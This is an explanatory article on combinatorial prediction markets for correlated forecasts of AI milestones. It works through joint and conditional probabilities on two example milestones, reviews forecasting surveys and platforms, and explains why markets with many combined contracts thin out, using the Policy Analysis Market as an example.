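# Combinatorial prediction markets for correlated forecasts of AI milestones

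## Binary events, contracts and joint probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. The organiser is usually more interested in the prices than in the trade, because a contract's price serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. A combinatorial prediction market covers a set of events. Traders can bet on any combination of them ("both happen", "the first happens without the second", "the second happens, given the first"), and the prices together form one probability distribution over all possible combinations of outcomes. An AI milestone is a stated achievement that either happens by a stated date or does not. Such milestones are a possible subject for a combinatorial market because they tend to arrive together, and the people who know most about one may know little about another.

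The basic unit is a contract on a binary event, which has two outcomes, yes or no. Robin Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) gives the usual form as "Pays $1 if event A happens". The holder gets nothing if the event does not happen. Economists also call such a contract a security.

Traders read the price of a contract that pays $1 if event A happens as the probability of A, written P(A). Suppose the contract sells for $0.50 and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance. She expects an average payout of $0.60, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% has an equally good reason to sell. A buyer's expected profit per contract, in dollars, is her probability minus the price, which is zero only when the two are equal.

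A contract's price can differ from traders' probabilities for at least two reasons. A trader who dislikes risk will stop buying before the price reaches her own probability. Money can also be worth more to her in one outcome than in the other, which economists call state-dependent utility. For example, a freelance illustrator might pay 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if AI takes her commissions, even if she thinks the chance is only 50%, because she would need the money more then. Hanson grants that both effects make it hard in theory to infer what people know from their estimates, but says that few people regard them as big problems in practice. He was writing long before anyone could bet on the automation of their own job, where the second effect would be unusually direct.

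### Two milestones as a running example

Two milestones will serve as the example throughout:

- **A**: an AI agent reaches 80% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027.
- **B**: OpenAI reports that its agents complete 80% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided by the end of 2027.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. It uses 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a human 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Human evaluators compare its output with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The score, or automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the agent's output is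 at least as good as the human's.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the top score, 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Milestone A requires about five times that score. The gap is probably smaller now, because the 16.1% predates Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in that model's coding, reasoning and vision.

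Milestone B rests on figures that OpenAI gathers about its own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October, agents working alone succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a separate breakdown by task type, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The 46% estimate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of those tasks changed over the period, so better choices about what to delegate may account for part of the rise. B could therefore come true partly because researchers delegate better, without a matching gain in what the agents can do.

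A contract needs an outcome that people can check with little argument, and the wording of A and B leaves some gaps. Evaluators had graded Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The Index reported a score of 16.1%, which would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the missing projects. The choice of grader matters even more. The Decoder reports that when the team tried AI judges in place of people, the AI judges' score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. A contract on A would have to name the grader and specify how to count missing projects. A contract on B would have to specify what happens if OpenAI stops publishing the figure.

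### From two prices to four states

Let P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.4 and P(A and B) = 0.35. These probabilities are invented for the example and are not forecasts. Extrapolating the two series above may well give higher ones.

A state specifies the outcome of every event. Two binary events have four states, and each further binary event doubles the number. The joint distribution gives the probability of each state, and these probabilities must add up to 1. The last column of the table gives the joint distribution if A and B were independent, with P(A) and P(B) unchanged.

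| State | Probability in the example | Probability if A and B were independent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| A happens, B does not | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| B happens, A does not | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Neither happens | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The marginal probability of an event is its probability taken alone. It equals the sum of the probabilities of the states in which the event happens, which is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 for A and 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.4 for B. Both columns give the same marginals.

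Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another occurs. To find the probability of B given A, written P(B | A), keep only the states in which A happens and ask what share of their probability includes B:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7

The same calculation on the states without A gives P(B | not A) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. So in this invented world, B is seven times as likely if A happens as if it does not. If A and B were independent, learning whether A had happened would not change the probability of B, which would be 0.4 in both cases.

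Two separate markets, one on A and one on B, would show only the prices 0.5 and 0.4. The probabilities of the four combinations of A and B must sum to 1, which leaves three free numbers, and the two prices fix only two of them. The third, P(A and B), could still be anywhere from 0, where the milestones exclude each other, to 0.4, where B never happens without A.

The missing joint probability matters to anyone whose plans depend on more than one milestone. For example, a labour ministry might be able to cope with either milestone alone but need emergency funds if both arrived. If its officials multiplied the separate prices of 0.5 and 0.4, they would estimate a 20% chance of needing those funds, when the chance under the joint distribution is 35%. They would also overestimate the chance that at least one milestone arrives, at 70% instead of 55%. Positive dependence makes it more likely that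 both milestones arrive, or that neither does, than multiplying the separate prices would imply.

Contracts on combinations of events supply the missing number. In the example, a contract that pays $1 if A and B both happen would sell for $0.35. A trader can also use it to bet directly on a conditional probability. Suppose she thinks P(B | A) is higher than 0.7. She buys one contract on "A and B" for $0.35 and sells 0.7 of a contract on A for 0.7 × $0.50 = $0.35. Together, the trades have no net cost and amount to a bet on B at a price of $0.70 that is cancelled if A doesn't happen. In that case, both contracts are worthless and she breaks even. If A and B both happen, she collects $1 and owes $0.70, for a gain of $0.30. If A happens without B, she loses $0.70.

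Conditional estimates are a large part of these markets' appeal. Hanson wants them above all for decisions, and his examples include the chance of war given that voters elect a particular president, and a company's stock price given that it dismisses its chief executive. But a conditional probability does not measure cause and effect. P(B | A) = 0.7 can hold even if A does nothing to cause B, for instance if better underlying models drive both. A company that tuned an agent narrowly to freelance projects might make A happen sooner without changing the prospects for B.

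### Correlated events and correlated experts

In this subject, "correlated" can describe either events or forecasters. Events A and B are correlated when they tend to happen together or fail together, and the joint distribution shows how strongly. Forecasters are correlated when they rely on the same information. Ten analysts who have all read the same OpenAI report are closer to one source than to ten. The table of states doesn't include what each forecaster has seen, so it can't show this second kind of correlation. Either kind can occur without the other. For example, the forecasters of two unrelated milestones may all follow the same newsletter.

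Both kinds bear on what a group of people collectively knows. The standard for this is the full-information posterior, the probability distribution that a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing everything that any participant knows. Hanson describes a slightly more ambitious ideal, a single consistent distribution over all the states that also takes in whatever people could learn with modest effort.

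The full-information posterior can differ from what any participant believes. Suppose everyone starts from the invented table. A grader then sees trial results for a new agent on freelance projects, and the results are three times as likely if A is going to happen as if it is not. An engineer sees separate evidence from research tasks that is three times as likely if B is going to happen as if it is not. The grader triples the probability of the states in which A happens, the engineer triples the probability of those in which B happens, and each then rescales so that the total is 1. The perfect reasoner sees both pieces of evidence and so multiplies the probability of "A and B" by nine before rescaling.

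| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Engineer | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Full-information posterior | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The grader's probability for B rises from 0.40 to 0.55 because the joint distribution links the two events, even though she has learned nothing directly about research tasks. The full-information posterior is also higher than either person's figure in every column. Averaging their figures for A would give 0.71, well short of the posterior of 0.86. Each estimate reflects evidence that the other lacks, and averaging treats them as competing guesses instead of combining that evidence.

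Adding the evidence together is right only if the pieces are separate. Suppose A starts at even odds and two graders each report P(A) = 0.75. If they looked at the same trial results, a perfect reasoner would also arrive at 0.75. If they looked at independent trials of equal strength, the odds on A would rise to 9:1, a probability of 0.90. The reports are identical in both cases. Hanson makes the general point that many different sets of information can lead to the same probabilities, so nobody can recover an expert's information from the estimate alone. This is a serious obstacle for any method that collects one round of forecasts and combines them by formula.

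### Simple and combinatorial markets

A simple prediction market covers one event or one number. Hanson's *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* notes that most of the several hundred organisations then using prediction markets ran simple ones, with one market per forecast and several traders in each. Such markets have a respectable record. According to figures Hanson collected in 2003, the Iowa Electronic Market was closer to the result of US presidential elections than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales 6 times out of 8. Elections and printer sales are very different from AI milestones, so this record supports the general method more than any particular use of it here. Simple markets also rely on traders to keep the prices of related events consistent. If the grader buys contracts on A until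 the price reaches 0.75, the price of B stays at 0.40 until somebody notices and trades on B too.

A combinatorial prediction market is a single market over all the states. It always has a complete joint distribution, and a trader can change whichever part of it she knows something about: a marginal, a conditional, or the probability of one particular combination. In Hanson's proposed design, an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of every bet, so a trader doesn't have to find someone else who wants to bet on the same combination. When the grader's purchase moves A to 0.75, the program leaves P(B | A) at 0.7 and P(B | not A) at 0.1. The price of B therefore rises in the same step to 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the engineer can start from that price.

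## How AI milestones depend on one another, and how forecasts of them are collected

In the invented table, A and B are likely to arrive together, but for no stated reason. Real AI milestones can depend on one another because the same things drive them, because one logically implies another, or because reaching one speeds up work on the rest.

### Shared drivers, logical order and feedback

The leading AI companies mostly build general models and sell each one for many uses, so whatever improves a model tends to raise its scores in several fields. Two of the main drivers are compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, and better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate them in one equation:

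C = k log F + b

C is a model's general capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations in its training, k sets how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held fixed, better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year. Equivalently, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, though estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

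Money and regulation act through these two. A funding crash would leave every company with less to spend on compute, and a general pause would delay both A and B. A rule that applied only to OpenAI would delay B but leave other companies free to reach A.

Some milestones logically imply others. An agent that scores 80% on the Remote Labor Index has also passed 50%, so a contract on 50% by a given date can never be worth less than the contract on 80% by the same date. A task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to these implications. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 AI agents would manage software tasks that take a person eight hours. They gave only a 40% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could reliably tell from video whether a chess player had touched one piece and then moved another.

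B could also create feedback, because it measures AI doing AI research. If agents complete most short research tasks at OpenAI, its next models may come sooner, which would help with A. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this effect at Anthropic. It estimated that since October 2025 a combined benchmark score for the company's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, and stressed how uncertain that guess was. With feedback, the timing of B also matters. Faster research would have most of a year to affect A if B happened in early 2027, but almost no time if B happened in December. A table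 of yes-or-no outcomes doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### One hidden driver reproduces the table

One shared cause is enough to produce the invented table. Suppose the pace of AI progress up to the end of 2027 is either fast or slow, with equal probability, and nobody can observe it directly. If the pace is fast, A has a 0.9 chance and B a 0.775 chance. If it is slow, the chances are 0.1 and 0.025. Given the pace, A and B are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

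| State | If fast | If slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.9 × 0.775 = 0.6975 | 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 | 0.35 |
| A happens, B does not | 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025 | 0.1 × 0.975 = 0.0975 | 0.15 |
| B happens, A does not | 0.1 × 0.775 = 0.0775 | 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.0225 | 0.05 |
| Neither happens | 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.0225 | 0.9 × 0.975 = 0.8775 | 0.45 |

The last column is the same joint distribution as earlier. A raises the probability of B here only because it is evidence about the pace. Once A happens, the chance that the pace was fast rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, and the chance of B becomes 0.9 × 0.775 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.7.

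A world in which A directly helped to cause B could have the same four probabilities. The two cases would differ once news arrived about the driver. Suppose a trader learns that the pace is fast. The right prices are then 0.9 for A and 0.775 for B, and knowing whether A happens no longer helps to predict B. If she only buys A until its price reaches 0.9, a market maker that holds the conditional probabilities fixed will move B to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64, which is too low. She has to trade on B as well, unless the market also lists the driver as an event to bet on.

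The pace of progress does seem to change, though describing it with only two speeds is crude. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend of the best models in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. However, on simulated histories with no acceleration, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### How far one factor explains benchmark scores

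If one driver matters most, a single number for each model should go a long way towards predicting its scores on very different benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Ho and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40 scores, 81%. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index built this way, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as drawing on 41 benchmarks.

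Other researchers look for the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrows this method from research on human intelligence, where the first factor found this way typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's test results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies a closely related method to a larger set of models, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies Krakauer's method to the data behind the index. The third row of the table is an earlier study that Krakauer cites.

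| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of models. A 2019 model and a 2025 model will rank the same way on almost any test, so a sample that covers many years makes benchmarks look more correlated. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, in which the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Krakauer also split the models by period and found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early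 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. That could mean that abilities are becoming less correlated, but the second figure is based on only four models.

All these figures describe existing models, but a market depends on how future outcomes are linked, which can be very different. For forecasting, milestones are correlated only through things that forecasters don't yet know. For example, if everyone knew that two scores would each rise by exactly ten points a year, the scores would be perfectly correlated across models, but learning one score would not help anyone predict the other.

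Forecasting errors give more direct evidence of how milestones are correlated. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed by the website AI Digest with what had happened by the end of 2025. The forecasts were too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%), and OSWorld, a test of computer use (60% against 72.6%). They were too high for the coding test SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%) and almost exactly right for two other benchmarks. They were also too low for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). If a single underlying pace of progress drove every milestone, most of the errors in a given year should be in the same direction, but these went in both. One year of results can't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that a correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks also holds between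 milestones.

The nature of the common factor is also disputed. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on everything, with a "contingent" world, in which abilities are unrelated and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. A weaker second factor in the data gives slight support to the contingent view. Models that rank high on it are good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which the company has built with coding in mind. In a contingent world, milestones arrive together only while developers keep funding all the abilities involved. If budgets tightened and companies funded coding but not visual work, B could arrive without A, since the Remote Labor Index includes visual work such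 as architecture and game development.

### Surveys and panels

Most forecasts of AI milestones come from surveys that ask about one event at a time. In a series of surveys of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that most of the researchers' other dates moved earlier too, as one would expect if ChatGPT had changed their view of a factor that the milestones share. The surveys did not require the researchers to state how the dates were connected.

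The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026, 264 of whose expert and superforecaster respondents had also taken part in the first survey nine months earlier. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100 and, assuming it would, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%), and the chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

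Other answers show why it is hard to combine separate forecasts. The same experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% without that condition. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects median forecasts from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, listed an 80% chance of AGI before 2039. Much of the gap may come from wording. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and more than half of the panellists have to agree that it exists.

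The panel's shorter-term forecasts are also hard to reconcile unless progress slows. METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. At 80% success, the longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the same rate of growth would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. But when asked directly when models would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030. The survey had no question about how a high figure for 2026 would change that date. By 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

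The wording of a question can also determine whether its answers are probabilities. One Forecasting Research Institute question asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each of three scenarios for AI progress, and the institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. But someone could be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid progress" without believing that rapid progress has a 25% chance of happening. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

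Among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This correlation between people's answers doesn't show how strongly any one of them thinks the events are linked. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three levels went up. Multiplying the forecasts, which assumes the events are independent, would have given a 12% chance of all three increases, but the same forecasts are consistent with any joint probability from 0 to 30%.

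Personal lists of predictions have the same gap. Ren and Khoja gave a 75% chance that AI would be able to make a mid-budget video game on its own by the end of 2027, and 70% that it would make a top-budget one by the end of 2029. If 2027 ends without the first milestone, the two forecasts are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 for the second.

### Many forecasts moving together in November 2026

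The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, publishes regular updates to its forecasts. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed little. METR then published its study of Anthropic, and within a week Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

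The update centres on one milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is reached roughly when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, the whole group expected it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Their biggest single reason was the METR study, which they took to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about 80% of METR's estimated speed-up.

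Forecasts for different milestones moved together because forecasters revised their estimate of a shared driver. Several people's forecasts also moved together because they had all read the same study, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

One of their methods works much as a combinatorial market would, by finding P(B | A) from a set of possible outcomes. Their simulation generates many possible histories of AI progress. They kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and among those the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median date moved later. The simulation therefore already provides a joint distribution over AI milestones, but it reflects one team's assumptions. Before the METR study, even Kokotajlo's version gave a speed-up that large by November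 less than a 4% chance, so the February date is based on a small share of unusually fast histories.

### Conditional questions and conditional trees

A few projects ask forecasters about dependence directly. In a pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The median answers were 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters (METR, 2025). The organisers then asked for the chance if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, and the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%.

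Assuming the condition more than doubled the superforecasters' median forecast, from 8% to 18%, but barely changed the experts'. Medians of different questions can violate the laws of probability even when each person's answers don't, so these figures call for some caution. Still, a single forecaster who held both of the superforecasters' median views could give the condition at most a 44% chance, since 18% of any larger probability would exceed 8%.

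*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to collect conditional forecasts about AI. The researchers asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They used the interviews to write 75 questions about events whose outcomes could be checked. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the chance of extinction would change if it did or did not happen.

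The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to shift her estimate. In the running example, A is very informative about B, because the outcome of A moves the probability of B from 0.4 to either 0.7 or 0.1, a shift of 0.3 either way. An event that would raise the probability of B to 0.9 but has only a 1% chance of happening is much less informative, because the average shift is only about 0.01. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The factor of nine is rough, because it is based on eight forecasters' quick judgments about remote events.

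A conditional tree is a simplified Bayes net, a graph that shows which events depend directly on which others. Building one takes a lot of labour, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend asking fewer questions per interview in future. Each of their questions asked how the risk of extinction depends on one event. A planner interested in milestones would also have to ask how the 75 events, which form 2,775 pairs, depend on one another.

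### Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Metaculus collects probability forecasts and scores them without betting. Manifold runs prediction markets with play money, and Kalshi and Polymarket run them with real money. Questions on all four usually concern a single event. Nearly all of the 123 forecasts that AI Digest had collected from Metaculus and Manifold by 26 June 2026 were of this kind. One of the few exceptions was an 82% chance that AGI would come before a room-temperature superconductor. The list included a 29% chance that an AI investment bubble would burst by the end of 2027, but no forecast of how a crash would affect the milestones on the list.

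Forecasts for separate questions can also contradict each other. In the list, AGI before 2039 had a probability of 80% and AGI before 2040 had 78%, although anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040. If these were market prices for the same definition of AGI, a trader could sell the first contract for $0.80, buy the second for $0.78, and keep at least two cents whatever happened. But few people will tie up money for over a decade to correct a two-cent error. A market with one joint distribution could not produce such prices, provided its list of states left out the impossible ones.

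Metaculus offers conditional questions in pairs, one on the probability of an event if another happens and one on its probability if the other does not. For two milestones A and B, such a pair and a forecast for A determine the probabilities of all four combinations of outcomes. For example, P(A) = 0.5, P(B | A) = 0.7 and P(B | not A) = 0.1 imply that P(B) = 0.4. But if Metaculus also has an ordinary question on B, its forecast need not be 0.4.

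Prediction markets have been slower to adopt conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, attributes this to the nuisance of refunding bets when the condition fails and to sports gambling attracting more customers. Contracts on combinations would remove the first problem. A trader could bet on B given A by buying "A and B" and selling enough of A to cover the purchase. If A didn't happen, both contracts would pay nothing, and the trader would break even without a refund.

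AI forecasters may be a cheaper source of conditional forecasts. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and several companies sell systems that answer conditional questions on request. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were then significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected them to improve gradually.

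Nobody appears to have run a combinatorial market on AI milestones. The surveys, trees and platforms provide many marginal probabilities and a few conditional ones, but these come from different people, use different definitions and were made at different times.

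## Why securities multiply with each event and trading thins

The most direct way to get the missing joint probabilities would be to list a contract on every combination of milestone outcomes and let people trade. That takes four contracts for A and B, and 2^n for n binary events.

The number of possible bets grows much faster than the number of states, because a bet can pay out in any set of states. With two events, for example, a bet that exactly one of A and B happens pays out in two of the four states. Each state is either in the set or outside it, so n events allow 2^(2^n) different bets, including one that always pays and one that never does.

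| Events | Contracts on single events | Contracts on "both happen", one per pair | States | Possible bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 256 | About 1.2 × 10^77 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | A number with 315,653 digits |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 | A number with about 323 million digits |

An exchange could list one contract for each state, meaning each possible combination of outcomes, and traders could assemble any bet from these, but the bundles would be enormous. With 20 milestones, a bet that one particular milestone will happen takes 524,288 state contracts, and a bet that at least 15 of the 20 will happen takes 21,700. Logical implications reduce the numbers a little. For example, milestones for reaching 30%, 50% and 80% on the Remote Labor Index have four possible states instead of eight, because reaching a higher score implies reaching the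 lower ones.

Listing only single events and pairs is far more manageable, at 210 contracts for 20 milestones, but it leaves most of the joint distribution undetermined. Suppose three milestones each have a 50% chance, and each pair has a 25% chance of happening together. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 12.5%, but the same prices are consistent with anything from 0 to 25%. For 20 milestones, the joint distribution has 1,048,575 free numbers, and the prices fix only 210 of them. Traders can't fill these gaps by bundling contracts. One contract on A plus one on B pays $2 if both happen and $1 if only one does, and no bundle of the two pays only when both happen.

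### How trade dries up in an order book

Most exchanges use an order book, a public list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Each offer stands until somebody accepts it or the trader withdraws it. A trade therefore needs two people who want opposite sides of the same contract.

With enough contracts, a buyer and a seller rarely meet in the same one. Suppose 1,000 traders each post one offer on one of the million or so states of 20 milestones. If they choose states at random, there is only about a 38% chance that at least two of them will pick the same one, and those two may both want to buy. With three milestones, each state would attract 125 offers on average. Real traders go where they expect to find other traders, so, as Hanson points out, substantial trading happens only in a limited set of contracts and there is little reason to make offers on the rest. An exchange for AI milestones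 would probably have busy contracts on a few famous milestones and empty order books for nearly all the combinations.

Traders also have to be present at the same time, because leaving an offer open is risky. Hanson's *Issues In Information Market Design* explains that a trader loses when public news goes against a standing offer but gains nothing when the news goes the other way. Suppose a trader thinks "A and B" has a 40% chance and offers to buy the contract for $0.37. If an ordinary seller accepts, she makes 3 cents on average. But news may arrive first that is equally likely to raise the chance to 60% or lower it to 20%. If the news is good, nobody will sell to her at $0.37, but if it is bad, someone who has seen it will sell her a contract worth 20 cents for 37 cents, and she loses 17 cents on average.

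In this example, the offer is worth posting only if there is less than about a 26% chance that news arrives before an ordinary seller does. To withdraw the offer in time, she would have to follow the news on every combination she had bid for. Offers also wait longer in a thin market, which makes them riskier, so traders post fewer of them and the waiting times grow.

Even when traders are patient, a lone expert can't find anyone to bet with. In Hanson's example, one person knows something about an event, and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. If she offers to bet, nobody accepts, so the price never reflects what she knows. Milestone B comes close to this case, since most people with direct knowledge of how OpenAI's agents perform on its research tasks work at OpenAI.

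### The no-trade theorem

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that people who differ only in their private information should not trade. The theorem assumes that the traders are rational, start from the same probabilities and have already hedged their risks. All this must be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The engineer from the earlier example starts with the same probability for B as everyone else, 0.4. She then sees evidence that has a 0.75 chance of being favourable if B will happen and 0.25 if it will not. Favourable evidence raises her probability to 0.67, and unfavourable evidence lowers it to 0.18. An outsider knows that she has seen evidence, but not whether it was favourable.

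She offers him $0.50 for a contract on B that is worth $0.40 by his own probability. But she would make that offer only if her evidence was favourable, in which case the contract is worth $0.67 and he would lose $0.17 on average by selling. So he refuses, as he would at any price below $0.67, and at $0.67 she has nothing to gain.

In a bet between two traders, one's gain is the other's loss. If both accept, knowing that the other accepts too, each must expect to gain on average across all the situations in which they would make that bet. But if they start from the same probabilities, those two averages add up to zero, so they can't both be positive.

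Real markets often break these assumptions. Some people trade to hedge, like the illustrator worried about losing her commissions. Hanson suggests that others are irrational or want to show off their expertise, but he doubts that new markets could attract much more of this activity without taking it from existing ones. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) models a betting exchange where traders disagree about the probabilities but are right on average. In this model, people who post offers earn more than people who accept them, so standing offers need not lose money.

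Whelan's data are soccer bets from Betfair Exchange, and many people bet on soccer for fun. Few are likely to bet for fun on a particular pattern of 20 AI milestones. An offer on such a contract is more likely to come from someone who knows something others don't, so others have more reason to refuse it.

### The Policy Analysis Market

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a market that was an extreme case of the counting problem. It covered economic, civil and military conditions in the Middle East, and in *The Policy Analysis Market*, Polk, Hanson and colleagues expected it to open in September 2003. It was to have contracts on five measures for each major country in the region, such as civil stability and military involvement with the US, and on five global measures, including US GDP and deaths from terrorism. Traders would also be able to combine these contracts or propose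 new ones on specific yes-or-no events.

The design was meant for people with narrow expertise. An expert on Jordan might know how the stability of its monarchy depended on the length of Iraqi resistance to the US, but not how long the resistance would last. She could bet on that conditional probability alone.

If the planned market is treated as 180 yes-or-no quantities, it has 2^180 states, or about 1.5 × 10^54. It was designed for 10,000 traders, or roughly 1.5 × 10^50 states per trader. Polk and colleagues expected trading to be thin even with that many traders. After laboratory tests, they chose an automated market maker instead of an order book.

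The market never opened. Critics feared that terrorists would trade on it to draw attention away from their real targets, but *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) points out that the market would not have let anyone bet on the place or time of an attack. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected more broadly, warning that manipulation was a particular danger if few people took part, because distorted prices could cause false alarm or a false sense of security.

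### How long a mistaken price lasts

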